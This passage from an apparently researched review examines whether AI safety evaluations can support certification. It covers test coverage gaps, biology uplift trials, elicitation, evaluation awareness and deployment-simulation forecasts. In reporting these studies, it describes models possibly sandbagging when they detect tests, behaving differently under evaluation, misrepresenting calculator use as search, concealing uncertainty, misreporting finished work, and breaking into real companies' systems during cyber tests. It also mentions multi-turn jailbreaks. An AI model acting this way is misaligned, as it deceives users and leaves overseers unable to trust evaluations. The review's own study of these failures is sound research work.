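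Barnett and Thiergart also worry about a developer's internal use of a new model, which is harder to assess because none of the counts above has a category for it.

### Whom the tests leave out

In a paper published in October 2026, Williams and Scurrell argue that evaluators test AI systems as if every user were a cognitively typical adult. In their view, this one error connects harms that researchers usually study separately, such as a voice assistant telling a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug and insurers allegedly using algorithms to deny care to elderly patients.

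They divide life into six stages and identify five factors that affect how easily a system's behaviour turns into injury:

- how well the user understands what the system is
- how easily the user can stop
- whether the user is still learning, or trying to keep, the skill that the system takes over
- how much damage the user's decisions can do
- whether the system is likely to replace human company

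For people over 65, four of the five factors are high, more than at any other stage. For adults between 26 and 64, only the power to act on the system's mistakes is high. Williams and Scurrell conclude that vulnerability peaks at both ends of life, but their table supports this better for the old than for the young, because children under eight have only two high factors, fewer than teenagers. The table is a proposal based on past incidents and developmental psychology, and nobody has measured whether the factors predict harm. Its main use is as a checklist for certifiers, who could ask which of the six groups a developer's tests include.

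Williams and Scurrell say that no set of tests is designed for older people's declining ability to judge what an AI system is. *GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had partly filled that gap in May. Its test prompts are based on 50 risks to older people. One asks how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark, which is fairly harmless for a young adult but dangerous for someone unsteady on their feet. A reply passed only if it both acknowledged the age-related danger and avoided encouraging it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 89.8% of the time and GPT-5.1 56.2%, while seven of the ten models failed more often than they passed. The standard is strict, and GPT-5.1 failed both requirements in only 13.6% of cases. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested. The benchmark also tests only the model's replies, so it cannot show whether an older user would understand the warning.

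Researchers have published several tests of how AI models treat children in 2026. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. Models' scores rose by between 8.6% and 46.8% when the wording hinted that a child was asking, and by a further 9.9% to 30.4% when the prompt stated the child's age. A general safety test that gives no clue to the user's age is therefore a poor guide to how a model treats children. *CAREBench* (2026) reports child-safety gaps in every frontier model tested. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (2026) reports that child-safety evaluations still have no unified guidelines, though 72% of American adolescents have used AI companions.

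*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models and warns that its scores do not establish that a model is suitable for adolescents to use unsupervised. A parent or school would want a certificate to confirm that suitability.

Claims about language coverage need similar care. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited 21 resources that included Hausa, Swahili or French. A dataset described as having 20,000 examples in 14 languages may contain only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in one of them, checked by a single person. The audit found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. Government institutes have run a well-made test in Swahili, but it covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, not self-harm or sexual content.

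Models that are safe in English are not reliably safe in other languages. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave models the same prompts in 12 South Asian languages, and the safety judgments agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Marx and Dunaiski, which found that translating a harmful request into a less common language no longer worked well as an attack, but that attacks spread over several messages still drew harmful replies roughly 42% to 71% of the time. Developers seem to have fixed the weakness to simple translation, which was easy to benchmark.

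### Situations nobody foresaw

Testers can also miss a familiar danger because it arises in an unfamiliar way. An agent that runs for a long time fills up its working memory and has to summarise what came before. Li and colleagues describe real incidents in which the summary dropped an instruction such as "confirm before acting", and the agent then did something destructive. The memory benchmarks they review would probably have missed these incidents, which involved no attacker, because those benchmarks simulate attackers who plant false memories or poisoned documents. Anthropic has also admitted that its tests did not include the situation in which its models misbehaved.

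In the table below, "tested" means that dedicated tests exist and are in regular use, not that they are accurate.

| Line | What a test would cover | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of risk | Biological, chemical and cyber misuse | Tested | In most developers' frameworks (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) |
| Type of risk | Autonomy and evading control | Partly tested | Six agent benchmarks, all in sandboxes (Li and colleagues, 2026) |
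| Type of risk | Manipulation | Partly tested | Several developers added it in 2025 (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) |
| Type of risk | Emotional dependence | Partly tested | Single replies, not months of use (Fan and colleagues, 2026; Williams and Scurrell, 2026) |
| Type of risk | Bias and unequal performance | Partly tested | Mostly by outsiders (Reuel and colleagues, 2025) |
| Type of risk | Concentration of power | Probably untested | Outside the scope of the main count of social impacts (Reuel and colleagues, 2025) |
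| Unit | One model answering one message | Tested | 143 of 210 benchmarks (Yu and colleagues, 2026) |
| Unit | Groups of agents | Partly tested | Nine benchmarks, all in sandboxes (Li and colleagues, 2026) |
| Unit | Failures spreading between agents in real use | Untested | No benchmark found (Li and colleagues, 2026) |
| Stage | Internal use | Unknown | Counts begin at release (Reuel and colleagues, 2025) |
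| Stage | After release | Partly tested | Fewer than half of organisations monitor (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) |
| Users | Children aged 7 to 11 | Partly tested | New benchmark, no common standard (Arif and colleagues, 2026) |
| Users | Older people | Partly tested | One benchmark of 50 risks (Fan and colleagues, 2026) |
| Users | Self-harm and sexual content in Hausa and Swahili | Untested | No native-language material found (Onuoha and colleagues, 2026) |
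| Situations | New forms of known risks | Partly tested | 33 of 210 benchmarks (Yu and colleagues, 2026) |
| Situations | Unanticipated behaviour | Almost untested | 2 of 210 benchmarks (Yu and colleagues, 2026) |

### Why the gaps exist

Some risks go untested because nobody has worked out how the harm would come about. The AI Security Institute tries to design its evaluations around specific pathways to harm, such as from a certain coding ability to an attack on critical infrastructure. Without such a pathway, it says, evaluators cannot translate test results into an assessment of risk. Any pathway from a chatbot to concentrated power would run through companies, governments and millions of users, and it is not obvious which of the model's abilities a tester should measure.

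For weapons, evaluators may know the pathway to harm but be unable to publish it. The institute says that detailed models of an attack often require highly sensitive information about methods and attackers. Companies also keep some tests confidential. This may be sensible, but outsiders then cannot tell whether a risk is untested or has been tested in secret. A certifier would need access to the confidential tests to judge how much they cover.

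Evaluators use harmless stand-ins for weapons work because direct testing is sometimes too dangerous. Research on vulnerable people faces milder versions of the same problem. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* uses invented scenarios instead of real adolescents' conversations. Onuoha and colleagues found that datasets often don't report whether reviewers agreed with one another in the least-resourced languages, in many cases because the researchers wanted to spare reviewers long exposure to abusive material.

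Testers favour what they can automate because other methods take longer. The AI Security Institute says that studies with human participants take too long to cover every ability of concern. Li and colleagues report that testing agents with ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model imitates the agent's tools, takes about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in a real sandbox. However, 31.2% of the failures ToolEmu flags are false alarms.

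Finally, some harms become visible only when huge numbers of people use a system. Yu and colleagues give the example of conversations about suicide attempts among American teenagers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. After accounting for how many teenagers use each company's product and how serious the shortcomings were, they estimated that the potential harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. The estimate rests on rough assumptions about usage and does not count actual injuries. Still, products with the same failure rate can do very different amounts of harm, which a test of the model alone would not detect. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies often assess a model early, while many serious harms emerge only after other firms have built it into their products.

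### Is full coverage a fair demand?

No developer could achieve "full coverage" if that means covering every risk. Nobody knows how many risks there are, so nobody can calculate what share of them evaluations cover. Yu and colleagues accept that unknown risks cannot be listed, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that a long list of risks can make coverage seem more complete than it is. Databases of past incidents help, but they depend on voluntary reports, which are more likely to describe incidents that attracted public attention.

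A certificate only needs tests for the types of harm, users and languages it claims to cover. It should also state what it leaves out, which only 72 of the 210 benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review do. On the evidence above, nobody could support a certificate today that a system poses no unacceptable risk of any kind, because that claim covers everything. But gaps in tests for dependence or for Swahili speakers are not a reason to reject a certificate that covers only biological misuse.

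It is also fair to ask developers to search for risks that no one has listed, and to keep searching after release. Researchers have already used language models to write large numbers of new tests. They have also observed groups of agents interacting, which exposed herd behaviour that no test of a single agent would have shown. Companies could at least commit to more than they do now. Stelling and colleagues gave the median company 16% for identifying risks, and calculated that a company that matched the best of its peers on every point would score 47%.

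When a certificate only has to cover the risks it lists, developers are tempted to choose the easy ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people and mainly protect AI companies. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Developers should therefore not decide which risks a certificate has to cover.

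## Do the tests measure the dangers they stand for?

A risk counts as covered once someone tests for it, even if the test measures the wrong thing. When evaluators test a model on harmless tasks in place of weapons work, they have to infer from the results how dangerous the model is. Anyone who signed a safety certificate would have to defend each step of that inference.

### From a score to a harm

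Claude Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the human expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test. To conclude from that score that the model poses a risk, an evaluator has to infer that it can solve practical problems in virology, that this ability would help an attacker more than a search engine would, and that the help would make a catastrophic attack more likely.

A test score can misstate a model's ability. The model looks more capable than it is if it saw the answers in training, and less capable if the testers used it badly. A faulty grader can cause either error. Even an able model may be little help to an attacker who doesn't know what to ask or can't tell good advice from bad, and it may help with a step that was never holding the attacker back. Whether help leads to harm depends on things outside the model, such as whether the attacker can get materials and whether the police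 notice.

Roughly, the extra harm from a model is

*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *D*,

where *N* is the number of people who attempt an attack, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are their chances of success without and with the model, and *D* is the damage a successful attack does. An uplift study estimates the two chances of success, and only for a harmless stand-in task. Researchers often report the ratio of the two, which can mislead. A 1.4-fold improvement adds 2 percentage points if the starting chance is 5%, but 20 points if it is 50%. A model might also raise *N* by making an attack look feasible, and no test of skill would detect that.

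Tests measure some dangers more directly than others. An agent that breaks into a realistic test network has done much of what a real intruder does, but answering virology questions correctly involves none of the lab work needed to make a pathogen. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that biological capability is harder to observe and measure than cyber capability, and that the point at which it becomes dangerous is less clear.

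### How well benchmarks measure what they name

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. For example, a mathematics exam for people without calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a language model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers, even if the examiners call the exam a test of mathematical reasoning.

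*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. The study started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by an AI model and then by people left 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, 29 experts recorded what its makers claimed to measure, which tasks and scoring methods they used, and what they concluded.

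Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is one of the disputed terms, which is a problem for safety certification. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The most worrying figure for certification is that only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, because that comparison would show whether a score means anything outside the test.

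The percentages are approximate. For the 46 articles that had two expert reviewers, agreement between the reviewers was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, so it is only indirect evidence about the specialised weapons tests in developers' reports. Those tests may be better because specialists build them around a particular danger, or worse because fewer outsiders can check them.

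### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

Biology is the best field for answering this question because researchers have tested the same danger in several ways. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices worked through eight sets of biosecurity-related problems on a computer, some with language models and some with only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

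*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on whether language models help novices. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type used in gene therapy research. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so answers blocked by classifiers cannot explain the result. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

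Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and a panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The models did help somewhat. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among those who attended nearly every session. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated an improvement of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

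The two studies are compatible. Zhang and colleagues measured whether a model helps a beginner find the right answer, while the laboratory trial measured whether a beginner can then do the work. An ordinary benchmark measures even less, because experts write its questions in technical language and no user is involved. Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice may not know which question to ask next or notice when a reply is wrong. Both groups in their trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

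The trial is therefore good evidence that benchmark scores overstated how much mid-2025 models could help beginners. Its participants were roughly the right people to test, since Anthropic's lower biological threshold, CB-1, concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, and four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates, most of them in the sciences. Claude Opus 4 was among the models they used. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its stricter protections for that model were "precautionary and provisional". Judging by the laboratory evidence, Anthropic was probably being cautious, which was reasonable when nobody had yet run such a trial.

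The result does not settle the question for later models. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Participants had just four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those given models never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But they left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they simplified some tasks, so a real project would be harder than their trial.

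The models have also changed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports on an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the trial participants' conversations with the models. The models had often given wrong advice, for instance about which DNA fragments to use, and 2026 models gave better advice. The analysis suggests that the novices failed partly because the models misled them and partly because they lacked practical lab skills. If so, the trial becomes less reassuring as the models improve, though better advice would help less with the lack of skill. The analysis scored only the advice, so it cannot show how many more people would have succeeded with a newer model.

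SecureBio's scientists also doubt that lack of practice is much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They base this on about 60 years of combined experience, and the low completion rates in the trial are some evidence against it. But the trial lasted eight weeks, and a determined attacker could practise for longer.

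A certifier would like a new trial for each new model, but the 2025 trial took eight weeks of laboratory work and its results appeared six months later. Two of the companies had released newer models before the participants finished.

### How Anthropic decides that a threshold has not been crossed

No trial could directly test whether a model has crossed CB-2, Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. In November 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it, based largely on exercises in which people worked with the model on difficult research problems and experts graded the results.

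Mowshowitz quotes the results of an exercise in which 32 participants had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Of these, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only superficially relevant and overestimating how new an idea was. It concluded that the model is very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at recognising what is novel or important.

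The judgement thus rests on a list of weaknesses. Anthropic described how it uses the other evidence in its card for the previous model, Mythos 5.1. In one automated test, the model has to predict how RNA sequences will behave and design better ones. Mythos 5.1 did better than three-quarters of the 57 skilled people who had taken it, and one of its eight attempts at the prediction task beat the best of them. It also passed the mark Anthropic set for predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble. Anthropic calls both tests "necessary but insufficient" indicators. A model that failed them would probably be below the threshold, but passing them proves little, and the experts make the decision.

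Those experts can disagree, and their evidence can support either conclusion. In the exercise with Mythos 5.1, five biologists worked with expert users of language models to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the teams with plant-disease specialists from the teams without. The strongest team of generalists outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepted the organisers' view that generalists with the model had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. In that respect the model comes close to substituting for experts, but the threshold concerns world-leading experts, and the plant-disease specialists still spotted technical problems that the model missed.

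Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but called the process "vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then makes up its mind. He expects somebody to find a way around the models' current weaknesses eventually, and is not convinced that this method would catch the change in advance. This is a serious objection to certifying a model this way, because its weaknesses are reassuring only while nobody can fix them. Anthropic said that better prompting and software partly fixed those of Mythos 5.1. The teams testing Mythos 5.2 also reported significant operational problems, some caused by the product and its tools, so part of the low feasibility score may reflect a bad set-up.

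The wording of the threshold has changed too. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic had replaced "significantly help" with "functionally substitute". In June, when it judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and said that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. On its face, that would have met the old wording. The new wording may describe the danger better, and Anthropic extended its biology safeguards to Mythos 5 and 5.1 anyway. A developer can take such precautions when it is unsure, but a certifier has to say whether the model met the requirement, and the certificate would be of little use if the requirement could change as models approached it.

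### Why a weak attempt proves little

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. As GPT-4 Turbo's results on CyberSecEval 2 showed, it can change a score enormously. The AI Security Institute lists several ways to raise performance:

- writing better prompts
- adjusting settings, such as how much the model's answers vary
- training the model further on similar tasks
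- getting past its safeguards
- building software around it, for instance to give it internet access or to query it repeatedly

Testers estimate how much a test understates a model's ability by repeating it with more effort and comparing the scores. Anthropic did this with the RNA test. Each model normally had two hours of computing with its tools and an allowance of one million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. In a second version, it had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in the second version, so the normal version had understated its ability, and the second may have too.

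The same comparison works for users. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them, so the novices weren't getting all they could from the models. The relevant score depends on the attacker. The institute suggests that tests of the danger from inexperienced people should use prompts that imitate them, perhaps taken from recordings of real novices. For a well-funded group, testers should try everything the group might try. A certificate that doesn't specify the attacker could present either score as the model's ability.

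Barnett and Thiergart argue that it is much harder to establish the upper limit of a system's abilities than to show that a test has understated them. If the score is still rising when testers have put in as much effort as they can, the last result is only a lower bound. Even if the score has levelled off, methods they didn't try might raise it further. The institute says it is an open scientific question how fully evaluations can bring out a system's abilities. A model might also deliberately underperform when it detects signs of a test.

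More effort can also make a model look more capable than it is. If testers tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, they measure how well they fitted the prompts to those questions. To avoid this, the institute keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and testing. Testers also cannot fairly compare two models if they spend a month on one and two days on the other, but the institute has not yet settled how much special effort each model should get when time is short.

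### Can quick tests stand in for slow ones?

The institute arranges its tests in three tiers, which it describes as a work in progress.

| Tier | What testers do | When | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests across many areas | To find possible concerns quickly | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| 2, standard | Tailored elicitation, new attacks and some expert red teaming | When tier 1 suggests a relevant increase in ability | 1–2 weeks |
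| 3, elevated | Full expert red teaming, and sometimes uplift studies | When there is a large jump in ability or tier 2 is concerning | Several weeks |

This is a sensible way to ration experts' time, but it depends on the quick tests detecting dangerous abilities. The institute itself says that tier 1 has low accuracy and gives little confidence that the most advanced abilities have been found. It also leaves open how far results from one tier can stand in for the next, and where they would miss a danger. Suppose quick tests detect a dangerous ability 70% of the time and slow tests detect it 90% of the time. If their misses are unrelated, running the slow tests only when the quick tests find a problem would detect the ability about 63% of the time, which is worse than using either test alone.

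So far, the evidence from biology mostly shows tests overstating the danger. High scores on quick tests led experts to expect much more help in the laboratory than the trial found. Overestimating is the better error for screening, because a false alarm leads to some weeks of testing, while a miss could let a dangerous model through. But one overestimate for one generation of models does not show that quick tests never miss anything. They may well miss abilities that appear only when a model works on a problem for days. Anthropic similarly says that its automated tests may not capture the risk from general improvements that make biological research more productive.

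Evaluators could settle the question by running both kinds of test on the same models, including models that pass the quick ones, and checking how often the results agree. They have little reason to spend weeks testing a model that has already passed the quick tests. Anthropic, for instance, says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. This saves effort and is probably safe in most cases, but then nobody collects the data that would show how often models pass a quick test but fail a slow one. A certifier could require slow tests on a random sample of the models that pass the quick ones.

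### Saturated tests, leaked answers and faulty graders

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer separates them. On the RNA test, Anthropic found that its original scoring hid differences between recent models, and it began reporting the middle score among each model's designs as well as the best one. Tests for other dangers have saturated too. In its August risk report, the company was less confident than before that the risk from automated AI research was low, partly because its most concrete tests of that ability had saturated. A certifier can still use a saturated test to confirm that a model exceeds an old threshold, but not to measure by how much.

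Contamination means that a model has seen the questions, or very similar material, in training. Bean and colleagues think this is likely even when developers act in good faith, and about four in ten of the benchmarks they reviewed reused material from existing sources. They give the example of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models scored significantly lower when researchers wrote new questions of the same kind. Weapons tests are less exposed to contamination if their makers keep them secret, which is why the RNA and virus-shell tests use unpublished sequences.

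Automated graders also make errors. In Bean and colleagues' review, 17.1% of benchmarks used a language model as a judge at least some of the time. The AI Security Institute uses language models to mark open-ended answers against experts' rubrics, and calibrates them with scores from human experts. In Anthropic's test of whether models can design DNA that evades screening, Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens, well below the threshold for even low concern. But the grader could reject designs that might work and pass others that would not produce a working virus, so the result could be too high or too low.

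## Do models behave in use as they do in tests?

A test with sound questions and a reliable grader can still mislead, because the model may behave differently once customers have it. Predictive validity is how well test results forecast a system's behavior in use. It matters less for tests of ability, since a model that can do something in a test can usually do it elsewhere. A tendency to deceive users or overstep instructions is less stable and may depend on how the model interprets its situation.

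Two kinds of evidence on this question appeared in 2026. OpenAI published forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave and checked them against real use. In several cybersecurity tests, models attacked real people and companies.

### How testers detect a suspicion

The best-known reason for a gap between tests and use is evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. The model may state this suspicion in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, or the suspicion may be visible only in its internal activity. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness from "evaluation invariance", the extent to which a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is in a test. A fully invariant model could recognise every test without distorting the results. Anthropic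 asks for something like this in its published principles for Claude. The model may say that it suspects a test, but it should act as if the consequences could be real.

Testers can look for a model's awareness of being tested in several ways, and the results differ a lot. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI Security Institute, used two of them on Claude Mythos 5 in simulated cybersecurity tasks. The tasks were really a test of alignment, which is whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. The model raised that possibility in its chain of thought in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers named alignment. The 2% figure misses anything the model did not write down, while the 45% figure may include guesses prompted by the question.

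Another method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified traditional test sets, built mostly from invented examples, as tests almost 100% of the time. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, which is a useful baseline for how often it mistakes real use for a test.

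Anthropic also examines the model's internal activity. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's internal activity connects its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. According to cheema, Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

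On a literal reading, Anthropic is reporting that awareness of being tested influenced the model's behaviour in 43% of its audits. But its system card gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, and cheema fairly complains that readers therefore can't tell how far to adjust their confidence in the results. The figure could be the same whether the model behaved better because it noticed a test or took more risks because it thought nothing was real.

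### What the model thinks the test is for

If a model suspects that its surroundings are simulated, for example that the company it is attacking does not exist, it may behave more recklessly than it would in real life, and the test would then overstate the danger. If it suspects that somebody is checking its conduct, it may behave better than it otherwise would, and the test would understate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues measure the two suspicions separately because they bias results in opposite directions.

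An OpenAI study published on 3 November 2026 also suggests that a test's apparent purpose affects models' results more than the mere knowledge that they are being tested. Telling models only that they were in a test changed their scores little, but telling them what the test was for changed the scores sharply, whether or not the stated purpose was true. The study also compared six models' results in agent safety tests with their behaviour in comparable real use. The models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what we would expect if models always behaved better when tested.

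Transluce, a research group that studies AI behavior, reported in August 2026 that models also adapt to who seems to be asking. This can be desirable, as when a model takes more care with a child. But a professional tester's prompts may not resemble the public's, and the model's replies to the tester may then differ from those the public will get.

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. The AI Security Institute has built a test setting that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, to give models fewer reasons to suspect a test. But realism can't remove the problem entirely, because a model can also mistake real work for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, all of which was real. They therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour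 just because the model said nothing was real.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

OpenAI's alternative is to take its test material from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, strips out identifying details, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
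2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. The developer fixes a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, counts how often it occurs, and freezes the counts as a forecast.
5. After release, the developer applies the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and publishes how far off the forecast was.

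The last step makes this unusual. Bean and colleagues found that most benchmark makers never check their results against anything more realistic.

The method also seems to remove most of the clues that a conversation is a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests.

OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of its GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For the latest, GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content that the company forbids and lies about the use of tools. It finalised the forecasts before looking at the real rates, but used a method it had improved after the model's release. The team analysed the earlier models retrospectively, when their outcomes were already available.

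### How good were the forecasts?

Knowing whether a problem is about to become more or less common helps with a release decision. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the real rate of some forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, were correct in 7 (54%), about what chance would give. OpenAI had been using those tests in its system cards and launch decisions.

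The estimates of actual rates were less impressive. A simple forecast is that every failure will be as common in the new model as in the old one. Deployment simulation was more accurate than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was no better. Williams and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories, which made the simple forecast hard to beat. Simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

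OpenAI emphasises the categories with large changes because they matter most to a release decision. That is reasonable, but nobody knows before release which categories will change greatly. A certifier would have to use all the forecasts, including those for categories where the old rates were better predictors.

The typical error was small, with half of the forecasts within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast between about 7 and 15. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The forecast before release was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

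Calculator hacking is a minor form of misbehaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team later detected it by running the automated audit on a simulation of that model's release. So the method could reveal a new kind of failure in one model and still give a badly wrong estimate of how common it would be in another.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product, such as tools that responded differently than they would in use. They calculate that with a perfect simulation of the product, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, though they had no such simulation to test this. The result is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict how customers will change their habits.

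Agents are harder to simulate because one task may involve hundreds of actions on files and websites that have since changed. OpenAI tried to simulate 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents based on GPT-5.4, using a second model to imitate the tools. At first, simulated runs passed for real in only 11.6% of comparisons, where 50% would mean that the judge was guessing. The figure rose to 49.5% when the second model had access to the original code and a database of past responses.

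The main study excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and the company's coding product, and it simulated only one reply at a time. Some of the grading depends on reading the model's chain of thought, so that grading would stop working if future models reasoned less openly. The method also can't find failures too rare to appear in the sample, and the most serious ones may well be that rare.

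### Can outsiders make the same forecasts?

An independent certifier would not normally have OpenAI's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether public ones could be used instead. They had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 conversations that volunteers contributed to the WildChat collection in 2023 and 2024. The results were surprisingly good for such old conversations. OpenAI puts the average error at 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for its own recent data.

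Most graders outside the company cannot read the models' full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from their grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. Errors increased most for concealed uncertainty, where a model hides its doubts from the user, becoming about three times as large.

The public data worked badly for the six categories of failure connected with agents, such as misreporting whether work is finished. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats with little tool use, so it contains few situations where these failures could occur. An outside certifier could use this method today to check a developer's claims about an ordinary chatbot, but would need the developer's data to check claims about agents.

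Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often a judge model found anything wrong with their replies to WildChat prompts. For 11 models, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, an automated Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios to provoke serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about dangerous tendencies or because Petri's overall score partly reflects everyday faults such as making things up. If the second explanation is right, a good overall score on a test of serious misconduct may be weak evidence that a model will avoid it.

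### When cyber tests reached real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found one more case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents. In each, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The tests ran without the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's released products.

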